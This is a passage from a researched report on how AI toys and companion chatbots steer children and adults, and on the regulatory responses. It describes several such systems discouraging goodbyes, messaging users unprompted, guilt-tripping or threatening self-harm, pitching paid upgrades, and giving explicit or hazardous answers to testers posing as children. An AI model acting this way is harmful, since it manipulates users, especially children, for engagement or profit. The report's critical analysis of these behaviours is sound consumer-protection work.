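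The adult got children to change their answers about conventions but had no clear effect on their answers to the moral questions. Children who had heard the doll's opinion were more likely than the control group to decide that teasing or hitting was OK, but their answers about conventions did not clearly change.

The evidence for this is thin, though the finding would be alarming if it held up. Only 12 children met the doll, there were only two moral questions, and the result (p = 0.03) is one of six, with no reported correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also didn't test whether the doll influenced children more on moral questions than on conventions. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children just wanted to see what the doll would do. One of them, Jamie, rejected the doll's first opinion, looked at the doll, and then agreed with it three times in a row.

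The doll failed at a second task, which was to persuade children to break a rule. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked them not to look in it, and left the room for five minutes. Some children were left alone, while others were encouraged once a minute by the doll or the adult to open the box. Eight of the 31 children opened it early, six of them with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children left alone. A boy called Casey moved the box out of the doll's reach and told it, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty."

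Casey seems to have taken the doll for a younger child who didn't know the rules, so the result is less reassuring about a character designed as a hero or a tutor. It is even less reassuring about one the child has known for months, because these children had met the doll only minutes earlier. Williams and colleagues expect an agent that looks or sounds like an adult to have more influence, and expect influence to grow with time.

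Children's stated trust in the doll was unrelated to whether they followed it. A boy called Avery rejected all of its opinions and often scolded it, then told the researchers that it always told the truth because "She is a very nice doll." Asking children whether they trust a toy may therefore reveal little about how it influences them.

### Three robots and an obvious mistake

Children may go along with a machine because they think it knows better or because they don't want to be the odd one out. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AI systems, calls these informational and normative conformity. In the classic test of the second kind, from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but when actors in the room all gave the same wrong one, participants went along with them about a third of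 the time.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated this with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimeters tall. The robots answered before the participant and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds.

Sixty adults took the test either alone, with three human actors, or with the robots. The actors made them less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect. Forty-three children aged seven to nine also took the test, either alone or with the robots. The children with robots did worse than those alone only on the rounds where the robots were wrong, so the robots were not just distracting them. On those rounds, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. With two wrong lines to choose from, random mistakes would have matched about half the time.

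This is better evidence of influence than the doll study, because the children could see the right answer and the control group shows how well they did without robots. But the study didn't test children with human peers in place of the robots, so it can't show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots into their school, although a parent who gives a child an AI toy could lend it authority in the same way.

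The contrast with adults is also less certain than the title suggests. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment by Salomons and colleagues in which people conformed to a group of robots in a different version of Asch's test. The paper attributes such differences to the setup and to how people relate to the robots.

The robots in Vollmer's study always agreed with each other, which matters because Asch found that conformity drops sharply if even one member of the group disagrees with the rest. A child alone with one talking toy doesn't face a majority, but an app with several characters could easily create one. Those characters might not even need to address the child. In an experiment described in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, by Kaneko and colleagues, people changed their liking for a topic more after watching a robot persuade another agent than after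 the robot tried to persuade them directly.

### When children catch a machine being wrong

Children don't believe everything a machine says. Researchers study selective trust by having an informant name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly, then seeing whether children accept its names for new ones. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, did this with 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged about four on average. The children trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not, but they kept trusting people who had been wrong.

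Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, found similar leniency toward people among 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Only the younger ones trusted an inaccurate adult more than an inaccurate robot. According to Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, three-year-olds noticed accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent person, while five-year-olds prioritized accuracy.

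*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports the selective-trust experiment closest to proactive steering. In an online game, 168 children aged four to seven guessed which of three made-up words named a strange object. Before each guess, a robot or a woman in a recorded video suggested an answer. Although the children knew nothing about the robot or the woman, 62% took the robot's suggestion and 61% took the woman's in the first round, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

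The partner was right for four rounds and then wrong for four. After one mistake, more than half the children in every group still took its advice. The share fell to 43% or less after two mistakes and 25% or less after three. Older children were more skeptical throughout. But they were more forgiving when the robot said "I am so sorry" than when the woman did, possibly because they thought she was only being polite. A company could easily script an apology to keep a child's trust after its character gives bad advice.

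*Honest machines?*, a review of research on children and technology, concludes that older children and adults are more likely than younger children to trust machines too much as sources of information, even though they are less likely to see them as having feelings or intentions. The participants in Flanagan's game learned right away when the robot was wrong, whereas people who look up a fact rarely find out so quickly if it is wrong.

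Selective trust gives children limited protection from steering because it depends on their noticing errors. A buzzer sounded when the robot's word was wrong, and in the other experiments the informant misnamed things the child already knew, such as a ball or a cup. Children get no such signal when a character says that a doll would be fun to own or that a politician is a good man. According to an article in Scientific American, four-year-olds look for more evidence before accepting a claim if they have noticed errors from the same digital source, but children who have never noticed one hardly check. Children may therefore do little to question recommendations from a character that is always right about spelling.

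Catching a mistake may not make the character less appealing to children either. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person naming objects. The children preferred to learn from whichever had been right, but socially they tended to favor the robot whether or not it had made mistakes. They also tended to think that an unreliable person, but not an unreliable robot, was wrong on purpose. That is a reasonable view of a broken machine, but it becomes a problem when a company has a reason to make the character mislead children. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* notes that novelty may explain some of the robot's popularity.

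### Studies with language-model characters

Most recent studies of language-model characters have been small and focused on design. *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025) tested a personalized story reader with 12 children, 14 parents and 13 experts, and found that children's preferences for the reader varied in complicated ways with the child and the family.

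*Lilo* (2026) describes a system in which 28 children aged 9 to 11 practiced handling an argument in a simulated group chat. A controlling program read each message and decided which characters should reply, how firmly they should hold their positions and whether a mentor should step in. The system was meant to help the children communicate, but a company with other aims could use the same controls to have several characters agree on an opinion and refuse to change it, much as the three robots did.

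In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built their own chatbots. Middle schoolers trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the design justified, while high schoolers' trust followed quality more closely. The two groups had different lessons and schedules, so age may not explain the difference. Some children judged a chatbot by whether it did its job, regardless of whether its answers were correct.

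One recent experiment included something close to a sales pitch. Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, had a robot head tell ten stories to 22 Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15. Eight were false or misleading, including one about people in Suriname eating penguins for dinner. In another, the robot invited the pupils on "the journey of a lifetime" to the site of a supposed battle with bears and urged them not to miss the opportunity. Most pupils fell for the deceptions. But the robot followed fixed scripts and took no questions, the lessons took place at school, and the study compared two robot faces but included no human teacher for comparison. It tested what the pupils believed and didn't establish whether any of them wanted to go on the trip.

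No published trial appears to have tested whether children follow a product recommendation from an AI character they know well. Vollmer and colleagues asked in 2018 whether people would follow a robot's product recommendations more readily than ordinary advertising, and the question still seems to be open for children. Anyone who argues that AI characters will sell better than a television character like Fred Flintstone, or that children will see through the pitch, is extrapolating from studies of line-length judgments, invented words and television.

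Such a trial would be fairly simple to design. A familiar character could praise one of two similar snacks, either in a live conversation or in a recording with the same words, and the child would then choose between them. A third group could hear the character talk about something else. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the character responding to the child. Existing experiments have not done this for products a child might buy.

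### The case for asking first

Dora posed every sum in the game, and few four-year-olds would have asked to practice adding one. Television producers have for years had characters ask children questions unprompted. According to the research that Calvert and colleagues review, preschoolers who answer a character's questions learn more of the lesson, follow the plot better and pick up more vocabulary. The children who answer may already have been more attentive, but the third Dora study adds some experimental evidence that answering helps them learn. Children answered more often when Dora was responsive, and this seems to account for part of their better results afterward.

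This evidence supports questions followed by feedback. It doesn't show that the character must choose the subject, because Dora asked the questions in both versions and no group had a Dora who waited for the child to start. A parent or teacher could choose arithmetic in the settings, for example, and the character could then ask any number of questions about it. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025), a study of how Brazilian children aged 9 to 11 use conversational agents, recommends similar designs that guide the conversation with structured prompts and use content selected by caregivers.

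Even a purely educational character can be designed to hold a child's attention. Calvert and colleagues suggest that future versions could track a child's eyes and use motion sensors to tell whether she is sitting in the middle of her seat. If she looked or moved away for long enough, the character could speak or make a sound to bring her back. A good teacher does much the same during a lesson, and the Dora game ended after about ten minutes, when the party was ready. But in a product with no fixed ending, the same feature would call a child back whenever she lost interest.

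## AI toys on sale, from scripted film plugs to the bans of 2026

### Cayla and the Disney films

The doll My Friend Cayla was on sale for years before researchers used it in the experiment on teasing and hitting. Genesis, a Los Angeles company, sold it for about $70 to families with children aged four and up. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), an analysis of three internet-connected toys, reported that the doll's script included plugs for Disney films.

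The Cayla doll contained a microphone and a speaker, and an app on a phone or tablet handled its conversations. When a child spoke, the app sent the recording to Nuance, a speech recognition company, whose server turned it into text. If the child had asked a factual question, the app looked up a keyword on Wikipedia and the doll recited part of the article. For small talk, such as a question about the doll's favorite color, the app used prewritten sentences. Cayla's remarks about how much she loved *The Little Mermaid* were also written in advance.

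Fairplay's *Internet-Connected Toys Are Spying on Kids, Threatening Their Privacy and Security* (2016) reports that the doll Cayla had dozens of lines about Disney films and Disney World. The Norwegian Consumer Council suspected marketing because ToyQuest, the company behind the doll's app, had licensing agreements with Disney and the children's channel Nickelodeon. The council did not report that Disney had paid for the praise. A toymaker typically pays for the right to use a licensed name, so perhaps nobody paid Cayla's makers to include the lines.

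A child had almost no chance of recognizing these lines as advertising. Four- and five-year-olds pick out television commercials by surface differences, such as length, and Cayla's plugs had none. The doll said them in the middle of a chat, without announcement, in the same voice it used to name its favorite color. Even an adult who overheard one could reasonably have taken it for part of the doll's personality, and would have had to see the whole script or know about the licenses to recognize it as marketing.

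Mattel's Hello Barbie, another of the three toys, talked about her friends and pets, which Mattel sold separately. These lines are harder to judge than Cayla's, because Barbie's friends belong in her stories. The *Hot Wheels* cartoon posed the same problem, because its story could not be separated from the product.

Cayla's makers also limited what the doll would discuss. The Norwegian app blocked the words for "homosexual" and "atheism", among others, but allowed "heterosexual" and "Christianity". A child would be unlikely to notice this steering, because the doll would just never talk about certain subjects.

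### What regulators did about Cayla

In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council took its findings to two Norwegian authorities in its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016). American advocacy groups complained to the FTC the same day. Most of their complaint concerned privacy, but they also objected to the undisclosed Disney lines, an accusation Fortune (2016) described as one of "stealth shills".

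According to EPIC (2017), a privacy group that had helped file the complaint, the FTC promised to review it, and Walmart and Toys "R" Us stopped selling the toys. In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), banned Cayla as a concealed surveillance device. It warned that a company could use such a toy to advertise to a child, but it based the ban on the hidden microphone. Shops in Norway and Britain kept selling the doll after the ban, the Norwegian Consumer Council reported.

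That July the American advertising industry's own children's unit, CARU (2017), referred Genesis to the FTC because the company had not properly answered its questions. CARU exists to review advertising, but it asked about privacy, security and packaging, not Disney. No regulator appears to have ruled on the film plugs. The German ban would not have covered a doll that recited the same lines but could not record or transmit sound.

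### How testers examine toys without a script

Cayla's lines were at least fixed, so an inspector could have read them all. Toys built on language models compose new replies and can answer the same question differently the next time, so testers buy the toys and talk to them.

The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organization, published its first tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). NBC News published *AI kids' toys talk about sex and issue Chinese Communist Party talking points* a month later, and Common Sense Media published its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) a month after that. PIRG tested toys again in late 2026, and Daily Voice reported the results in *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

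| Test | Toys | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, November 2025 | Kumma (teddy bear), Grok (stuffed rocket), Miko 3 (small robot with a screen) | Conversations of up to an hour, with the user's age set to 5 on Grok and Miko 3 |
| NBC News, December 2025 | Miko 3, Grok, Alilo Smart AI Bunny, Miiloo, Sunflower Warmie | Questions to each toy, including some on physical safety |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Miko 3, Grem, Bondu | Set questions and free play, on accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13 |
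| PIRG, November 2026, in Daily Voice | Seven toys, including Kumma, Grok, the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda | Conversations, some of them long |

PIRG bought a fourth toy in 2025, Robot MINI, but it could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The company Curio makes the Grok rocket, which is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name.

The testers posed as children, so these tests show what a toy can say but not how often a real child would hear it. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children, but the testers had deliberately raised risky subjects. In its survey, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, though a third of these parents were unsure what it had said. The rate in ordinary play could be far from either figure.

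Researchers at the University of Cambridge observed 14 children playing with Gabbo, another Curio toy, which came closer to ordinary play than testing by adults. A study of that size can reveal problems that adult testers miss, but it can't show how common they are.

### Toys that object to goodbyes

All three toys in PIRG's 2025 tests encouraged further conversation. Kumma asked follow-up questions, Grok suggested new topics or games, and Miko 3 displayed four more questions or activities after each exchange. This is weak evidence that the toys were designed to prolong use, because a conversational toy that never asked anything would be dull, and children learned more from a Dora character who asked questions and responded to their answers.

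The toys' reactions to goodbyes are better evidence. Murray and colleagues found that two of the three toys at times discouraged the tester from leaving. When one tester told Miko 3 it was time to leave, the robot answered, "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you," and added that it would be there whenever the user came back. When a tester asked, "Can I go now?", the robot made a scared face, put its hands to its face and suggested another activity. It also said it "would feel very sad" if the user left, but only after the tester asked how it would feel. At other times the toys did not object, as when Grok signed off with "Catch you later, space explorer."

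Some of Miko's resistance may have been a malfunction. When a tester said, "I want to play with my friends," the robot started a nursery rhyme video, which Murray and colleagues considered perhaps its most disconcerting response. But in Common Sense Media's tests, the same model played "Mary Had a Little Lamb" after the tester named a different favorite song, and resumed it each time the tester pressed stop. The robot could easily have misinterpreted "play" as a request for music. The child is delayed either way, but a rule against deliberately manipulative design might not cover a speech recognition error.

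When a tester with an account for a six-year-old stopped talking to Bondu, the toy sent several follow-up messages to bring her back. This is the clearest case in these tests of a toy proactively steering a user to prolong use, because it was responding only to her silence. When a tester worried about using it too much, Bondu replied, "I'm real as your friend."

Miko 3 also gave the user gems for each day of play, a method familiar from phone games. The user could exchange the gems for stickers, and the sticker list showed which ones were still locked and how many gems each required.

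Common Sense Media concluded that companies deliberately design these toys to create emotional attachment, and that this can make children dependent on them. The claim about design is plausible, since the toys remember conversations and present themselves as friends. Miko 3 introduces itself as a "best buddy" when the child opens the box. But the tests didn't show that this can make children dependent, because they didn't measure whether any child became attached, played for longer or spent less time with friends.

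Most parents do not seem to want this friendship for their children. In Common Sense Media's survey, 70% said it was very or extremely important that an AI toy help their child learn, and 56% did not want it to be a companion. So a company that uses friendship to prolong play can't assume that parents agreed to this when they bought the toy.

### Paid content and upgrade pitches

Miko 3 also advertised paid content to the child. Its screen showed four suggestions, and sometimes one of them was for content that required a subscription, at $14.99 a month or $99 a year. Murray and colleagues saw "Please open Disney Stories" and "Please open Barbie Vlogger". Such prompts appeared whether or not the family subscribed.

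These suggestions are worded as the child's requests to the robot, so if she taps one, it could look as though she asked for Barbie herself. A rule that prohibits only unrequested recommendations would need to count the on-screen suggestion itself as a recommendation. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by wording its pitch as the child's request.

Murray and colleagues thought that a child who kept running into locked content might become frustrated and ask a parent to subscribe. This is a reasonable worry, but the tests didn't include any children or parents. The subscription pitch they documented was also written on a screen. Common Sense Media criticizes the toys' subscriptions at length, but it doesn't quote any toy telling a child aloud to upgrade.

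It did find payment built into the products in other ways. Some toys required a credit card before play, and some limited free use to 30 hours a month. A toy that calls a child back whenever she goes quiet will use up those hours sooner, which gives the company a financial reason to prolong play. The tests can't show that the company wrote the follow-up messages for this purpose.

Targeted advertising has also been feared more often than documented. Cayla's privacy policy allowed Genesis to use personal information to target advertisements, but the Norwegian Consumer Council found no sign in its technical tests that Genesis was receiving any data from the doll.

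### Ideas and opinions

The most alarming steering in the 2025 tests probably served nobody's purpose. In longer conversations, Kumma discussed sex in explicit detail with PIRG's testers. The testers raised the subject, but the bear added sexual ideas they had not mentioned and asked which ones sounded like fun. FoloToy, which makes Kumma, had nothing to gain from this and temporarily stopped selling its AI toys after PIRG published the results.

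The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and FoloToy's safeguards failed as the conversations got longer. OpenAI had said that safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A company can therefore produce proactive steering by accident, and a rule based only on the company's intent would not cover it.

In 2026 Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice. But the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny gave sexually explicit answers. The bunny is marketed for children as young as three. When a tester asked it where to find plastic bags, which are a suffocation hazard, it listed places in the house and then encouraged a search, saying, "Let's try checking those spots."

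There is less evidence on political and religious opinions. NBC News found that Miiloo, a toy sold by Miriat, repeated positions of the Chinese Communist Party. But it did so in response to testers' questions, so the finding doesn't show that the toy raises politics unprompted. Miriat may not have chosen the answers, since they can come from the language model a toy uses. A parent would have good reason to object either way, but whether the answers are propaganda depends on what Miriat intended.

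The toys in PIRG's first tests also answered questions about religion. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, called the Bible "a mix of history and imagination". Curio told parents in its app that its toys did not discuss "politics or other sensitive subjects", yet the Grok rocket answered questions about God. It answered cautiously, mostly saying that people believe different things. Murray and colleagues reasonably point out that some parents would still prefer to have that conversation themselves.

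Some of the steering was in the child's interest. When a question was too adult, Miko 3 often suggested that a grown-up could explain it better. Few parents would want to ban this, though it is also an unrequested recommendation.

### California and New York ban the toys

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 867, which bans toys with chatbots for children under 16 until 2031. On November 24, New York's governor signed a similar ban lasting five years. Both bans apply regardless of what the chatbot says, so a bear that says goodbye cheerfully and never mentions a product is banned along with one that begs the child to stay and advertises a subscription.

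Events in the days before the New York signing helped the case for a ban. PIRG's second set of tests included the Alilo bunny, which had given sexually explicit answers the year before. Its maker had told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG called whatever fix it had made "insufficient". Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys that PIRG flagged.

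On November 23, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys likely to be used by children under 16 until independent tests showed that the toys were safe. Neither company agreed to the suspension in its reply. Amazon said that it required sellers to follow the law and supported the industry's efforts to add safeguards, and eBay said that it complied with the law and kept its policies under review.

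The best argument for the bans is that nobody can yet check these toys well enough to certify them. A toy that passes a ten-minute test may fail after an hour, and a company can change the model or its instructions after the sale. Parents would struggle to catch what testers miss. Common Sense Media found that transcripts for parents omitted words without explanation, that alerts about risky content arrived late, and that there were no safeguards against emotional attachment.

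The companies behind the language models are also cautious about young children. OpenAI told PIRG that it does not allow users under 13, yet toy companies use its models in products for much younger children. OpenAI said its policies require toy companies to keep minors safe and that it monitors for violations. Murray and colleagues could not determine whether toymakers had to use OpenAI's safety tools, or whether they did.

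A presence test is also easy to enforce. An inspector only has to check whether a toy has a chatbot and who the toy is for, much as anyone with a recording can check whether a Hot Wheels commercial ran during a Hot Wheels show. The inspector doesn't have to decide whether Miko's scared face was manipulative, what Miriat intended, or whether a nursery rhyme was a mistake.

The main argument against the bans is that they prohibit useful toys along with harmful ones. Kumma's improvement suggests that a company can fix at least some problems within a year when testers expose them, although avoiding sexual topics is probably easier than making a toy that doesn't foster attachment. A ban on specific conduct would reward such fixes, but under the California and New York bans, a company that makes a safer toy gains nothing in those states until the bans end.

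PIRG acknowledges that chatbots could help children learn, and The National (2025) noted this optimism in PIRG's December analysis. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in elementary school classes for learners of English. But this is evidence for specialized teaching software, and none of the product tests measured learning. Common Sense Media found no evidence that AI toys teach better than ordinary toys or time with a parent. A family that has to wait until 2031 for an AI toy therefore probably loses little, especially if the child is very young.

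Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy" and that AI toys often break this rule. Even a toy that suggests only wholesome games may do too much of the imagining for the child. The 90/10 split is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result, but it raises a concern that better safeguards against sexual content or selling would not address.

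The age limit is harder to defend with the current evidence. Common Sense Media recommended against AI toys for children aged 5 and under and advised caution for ages 6 to 12. Its test accounts listed ages no higher than 13, and PIRG's first tests used an age of 5. These results support a precautionary ban for preschoolers much better than one for 15-year-olds, who are more likely to recognize a sales pitch, though recognizing it doesn't always protect them.

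An age limit also depends on deciding whom a toy is for. The coalition found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, and many of the listings promoted the toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Common Sense Media found toys labeled 13 and over whose advertisements showed children aged three to eight. Companies could avoid the bans by changing the label if officials relied on it alone, so officials will also have to look at the toy and its advertising.

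In December 2026, advocates were urging other states to adopt their own bans, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). But a ban on toys does not cover the same character in an app. A company could move its talking bear from a toy to a tablet app, where the bear could still ask the child to stay unless a separate law on what chatbots may say prevented it.

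## Companion apps that message first, resist goodbyes or carry advertising

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. But most of the research on how companion apps keep people using them involves adults, and some of the apps, including Replika and Nomi, officially admit only adults.

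### How the apps answer a goodbye

Users can leave a companion app by closing it, but many say goodbye first. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations across three collections of chats, and more often in longer conversations. An app that detects a goodbye can try to change the user's mind before she leaves.

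De Freitas and colleagues tested how PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish respond at that moment. A language model played the user for four exchanges of small talk. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app. No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the paper's abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells".

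Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They rated 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. A single app can't show that a company's business model explains the difference, but Flourish's 200 replies show that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

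It is harder to tell whether the other companies intended the pleading. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users can create characters on such platforms. A character written as a jealous boyfriend may act like one even if the company doesn't want longer sessions. But the company still chooses the model and decides what to reward in training.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of general-purpose models, suggests that those choices matter. It had a language model play four adults who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot, and scored eight models on how far they encouraged the attachment, including whether they made unprompted emotional appeals or expressed distress when a session ended. Models from the same company scored much more alike than models from different companies, so a company can probably reduce the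 behavior through training. The sizes of the effects are less reliable, because the two AI judges that scored the replies led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons. The benchmark also deliberately left out minors.

### What kept adults from leaving

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 American adults, aged 42 on average, chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie either wished them a peaceful day or gave one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and they could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 American adults read one of these replies, with the neutral one worded more plainly, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

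| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
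| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Some of the apps' replies fitted more than one type. In a sixth type, which the researchers did not test, the character carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. This type made up 3% of manipulative replies.

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement roughly fits only the increase in messages, since time rose about sixfold at most. The most effective tactic kept people less than a minute and a half longer. That is not much for one evening, but an app can repeat the tactic every day. Participants were leaving because their paid session had ended, which may be easier to delay than leaving for dinner or homework.

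The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which worked by making people curious. Several of the others mostly annoyed people into writing back briefly. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain why people stayed. In 250 of the continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another offered to come back after eight that evening after Jessie refused to let them go.

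Participants who read the curiosity hook were no more likely to want to quit the app than those who read the neutral goodbye, but the needy and controlling replies put people off strongly. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the pleading and keep the hook. A rule against guilt or begging would not cover the hook, which kept adults in the conversation longest. Requiring a character to answer a goodbye with a goodbye would cover all six types, and inspectors wouldn't have to decide which replies were manipulative.

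A child who believes that characters have feelings might respond differently from an adult who jokes about one ceasing to exist. Guilt may also have more effect in an established relationship. In a third experiment, with 1,160 American adults, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat, but these were all first conversations.

### Companions people have known for months

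Research on longer relationships includes interviews and chat logs, but no experiments of this kind. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with an AI companion when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared parts of their chat histories.

Many of the companions ended each reply with a question, and some set up the next conversation before the current one was over. One told a man leaving for school that it wanted to hear about his day that night. A woman who had decided to delete the app after her exams said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When another woman tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened to kill itself. A user had based that companion on a character with a mental illness from a novel, so the threat may have come from the role-play. It still frightened her, and she said she was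 scared to try an AI relationship again.

The interviews covered only sixteen people, recruited mostly through online forums, so they can't show how common any of this is. Some participants were also using general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the behavior is not limited to apps sold as companions. The interviews suggest that guilt, which had no detectable effect in a 15-minute chat, can affect someone who has known the character for months. Several participants felt responsible for their companion's feelings, and one kept swearing that she loved her companion because it would not accept that she did.

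The most direct evidence from teenagers comes from posts on Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using it for comfort or creative play and later described lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "unhealthy", so the sample can't show how common these problems are among teenagers. It also can't show that chatbots urging users to stay when they say goodbye caused the overuse.

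The teenagers who cut back often did so because they noticed the harm or got busier offline. Others left out of frustration with new restrictions on the platform. This gives some support to Namvarpour and colleagues' recommendation to make these apps easier to leave.

### Messages that arrive before the user does

Unlike an appeal made when a user says goodbye, a notification can reach her after she has left the app, even at school. In 2025 Business Insider obtained training documents describing a Meta project called Omni, which was preparing chatbots to send people follow-up messages. The purpose was to increase engagement, according to The Decoder. The feature was for the customizable characters people build in Meta's AI Studio, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

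Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing AI characters that send users follow-up messages, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*. In the sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offered "recommendations for your next movie night". A character could write only within 14 days of a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user ignored the follow-up, the character was not to send another.

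The limit of one unanswered message is sensible because it prevents the repeated appeals that the AI toy Bondu sent when a tester went quiet, and anyone with the message log can check whether it was followed. The five-message threshold protects much less, since a child could pass it in two minutes. The limits apply to how often a character writes, not to what it offers, so they would not stop a paid movie recommendation.

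It is not clear whether minors ever received these messages. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reports that test accounts with ages set under 18 got an error instead of the AI Studio page. But in October 2025 Meta still let teenagers chat with a limited group of characters. It has since closed all its characters to teenagers, at least for now.

Rauh and colleagues tested five companion apps in November 2025, staying away for 4 hours and then for 25 hours to see what would arrive. All five nudged the user to return regularly, for example with daily rewards, notifications or a character expressing worry about the absence. Linky sent large numbers of unsolicited messages, and because it also lets people chat with each other, the testers often couldn't tell whether a message came from a person or a character. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app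 currency for turning on notifications.

Such messages can affect someone who cares about the character. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend's city when her companion sent notifications asking, "why are you with a person and not me right now?" Another felt that her companion genuinely cared about her because he would suddenly bring up small details from much earlier chats. Software can do this with any detail it has saved.

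Some unprompted messages are hard to object to, such as a reminder to practice Spanish at a time the user chose. The messages in these studies are a problem because the company chose when to send them and often used the relationship to draw the user back.

### Advertising around the chat

HiWaifu, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, plays an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. This is irritating, but it is more consistent with the separation principle than the subtler methods are, because the advertisement interrupts the conversation and isn't disguised as part of it.

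Replika's subscription screens come closer to host-selling. The companion stands in the background while the user decides whether to pay, and it expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. Paradot told a tester that it was creating memories of their conversations, but when the tester tried to view them, it first showed a pitch for a paid upgrade. Both apps are selling a better version of the relationship. A rule against characters promoting toys or snacks would not cover this unless it counted a subscription to the character as a product.

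Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 manipulative design features across the five apps, but they sometimes disagreed about whether a feature was manipulative or ordinary marketing, as when a character thanked the user for a purchase. They tested the apps as new adult users and did not measure anyone's spending.

A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot can place an advertisement in a labeled box next to the answer or have the model recommend the product in its reply. OpenAI chose the first approach when it announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote.

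A labeled box marks advertising on a screen the way an announcement before a commercial does on television, and both work less well for children who don't understand them. A toy or voice companion has no obvious equivalent to the box and would have to announce the advertisement aloud.

### Recommendations inside the reply

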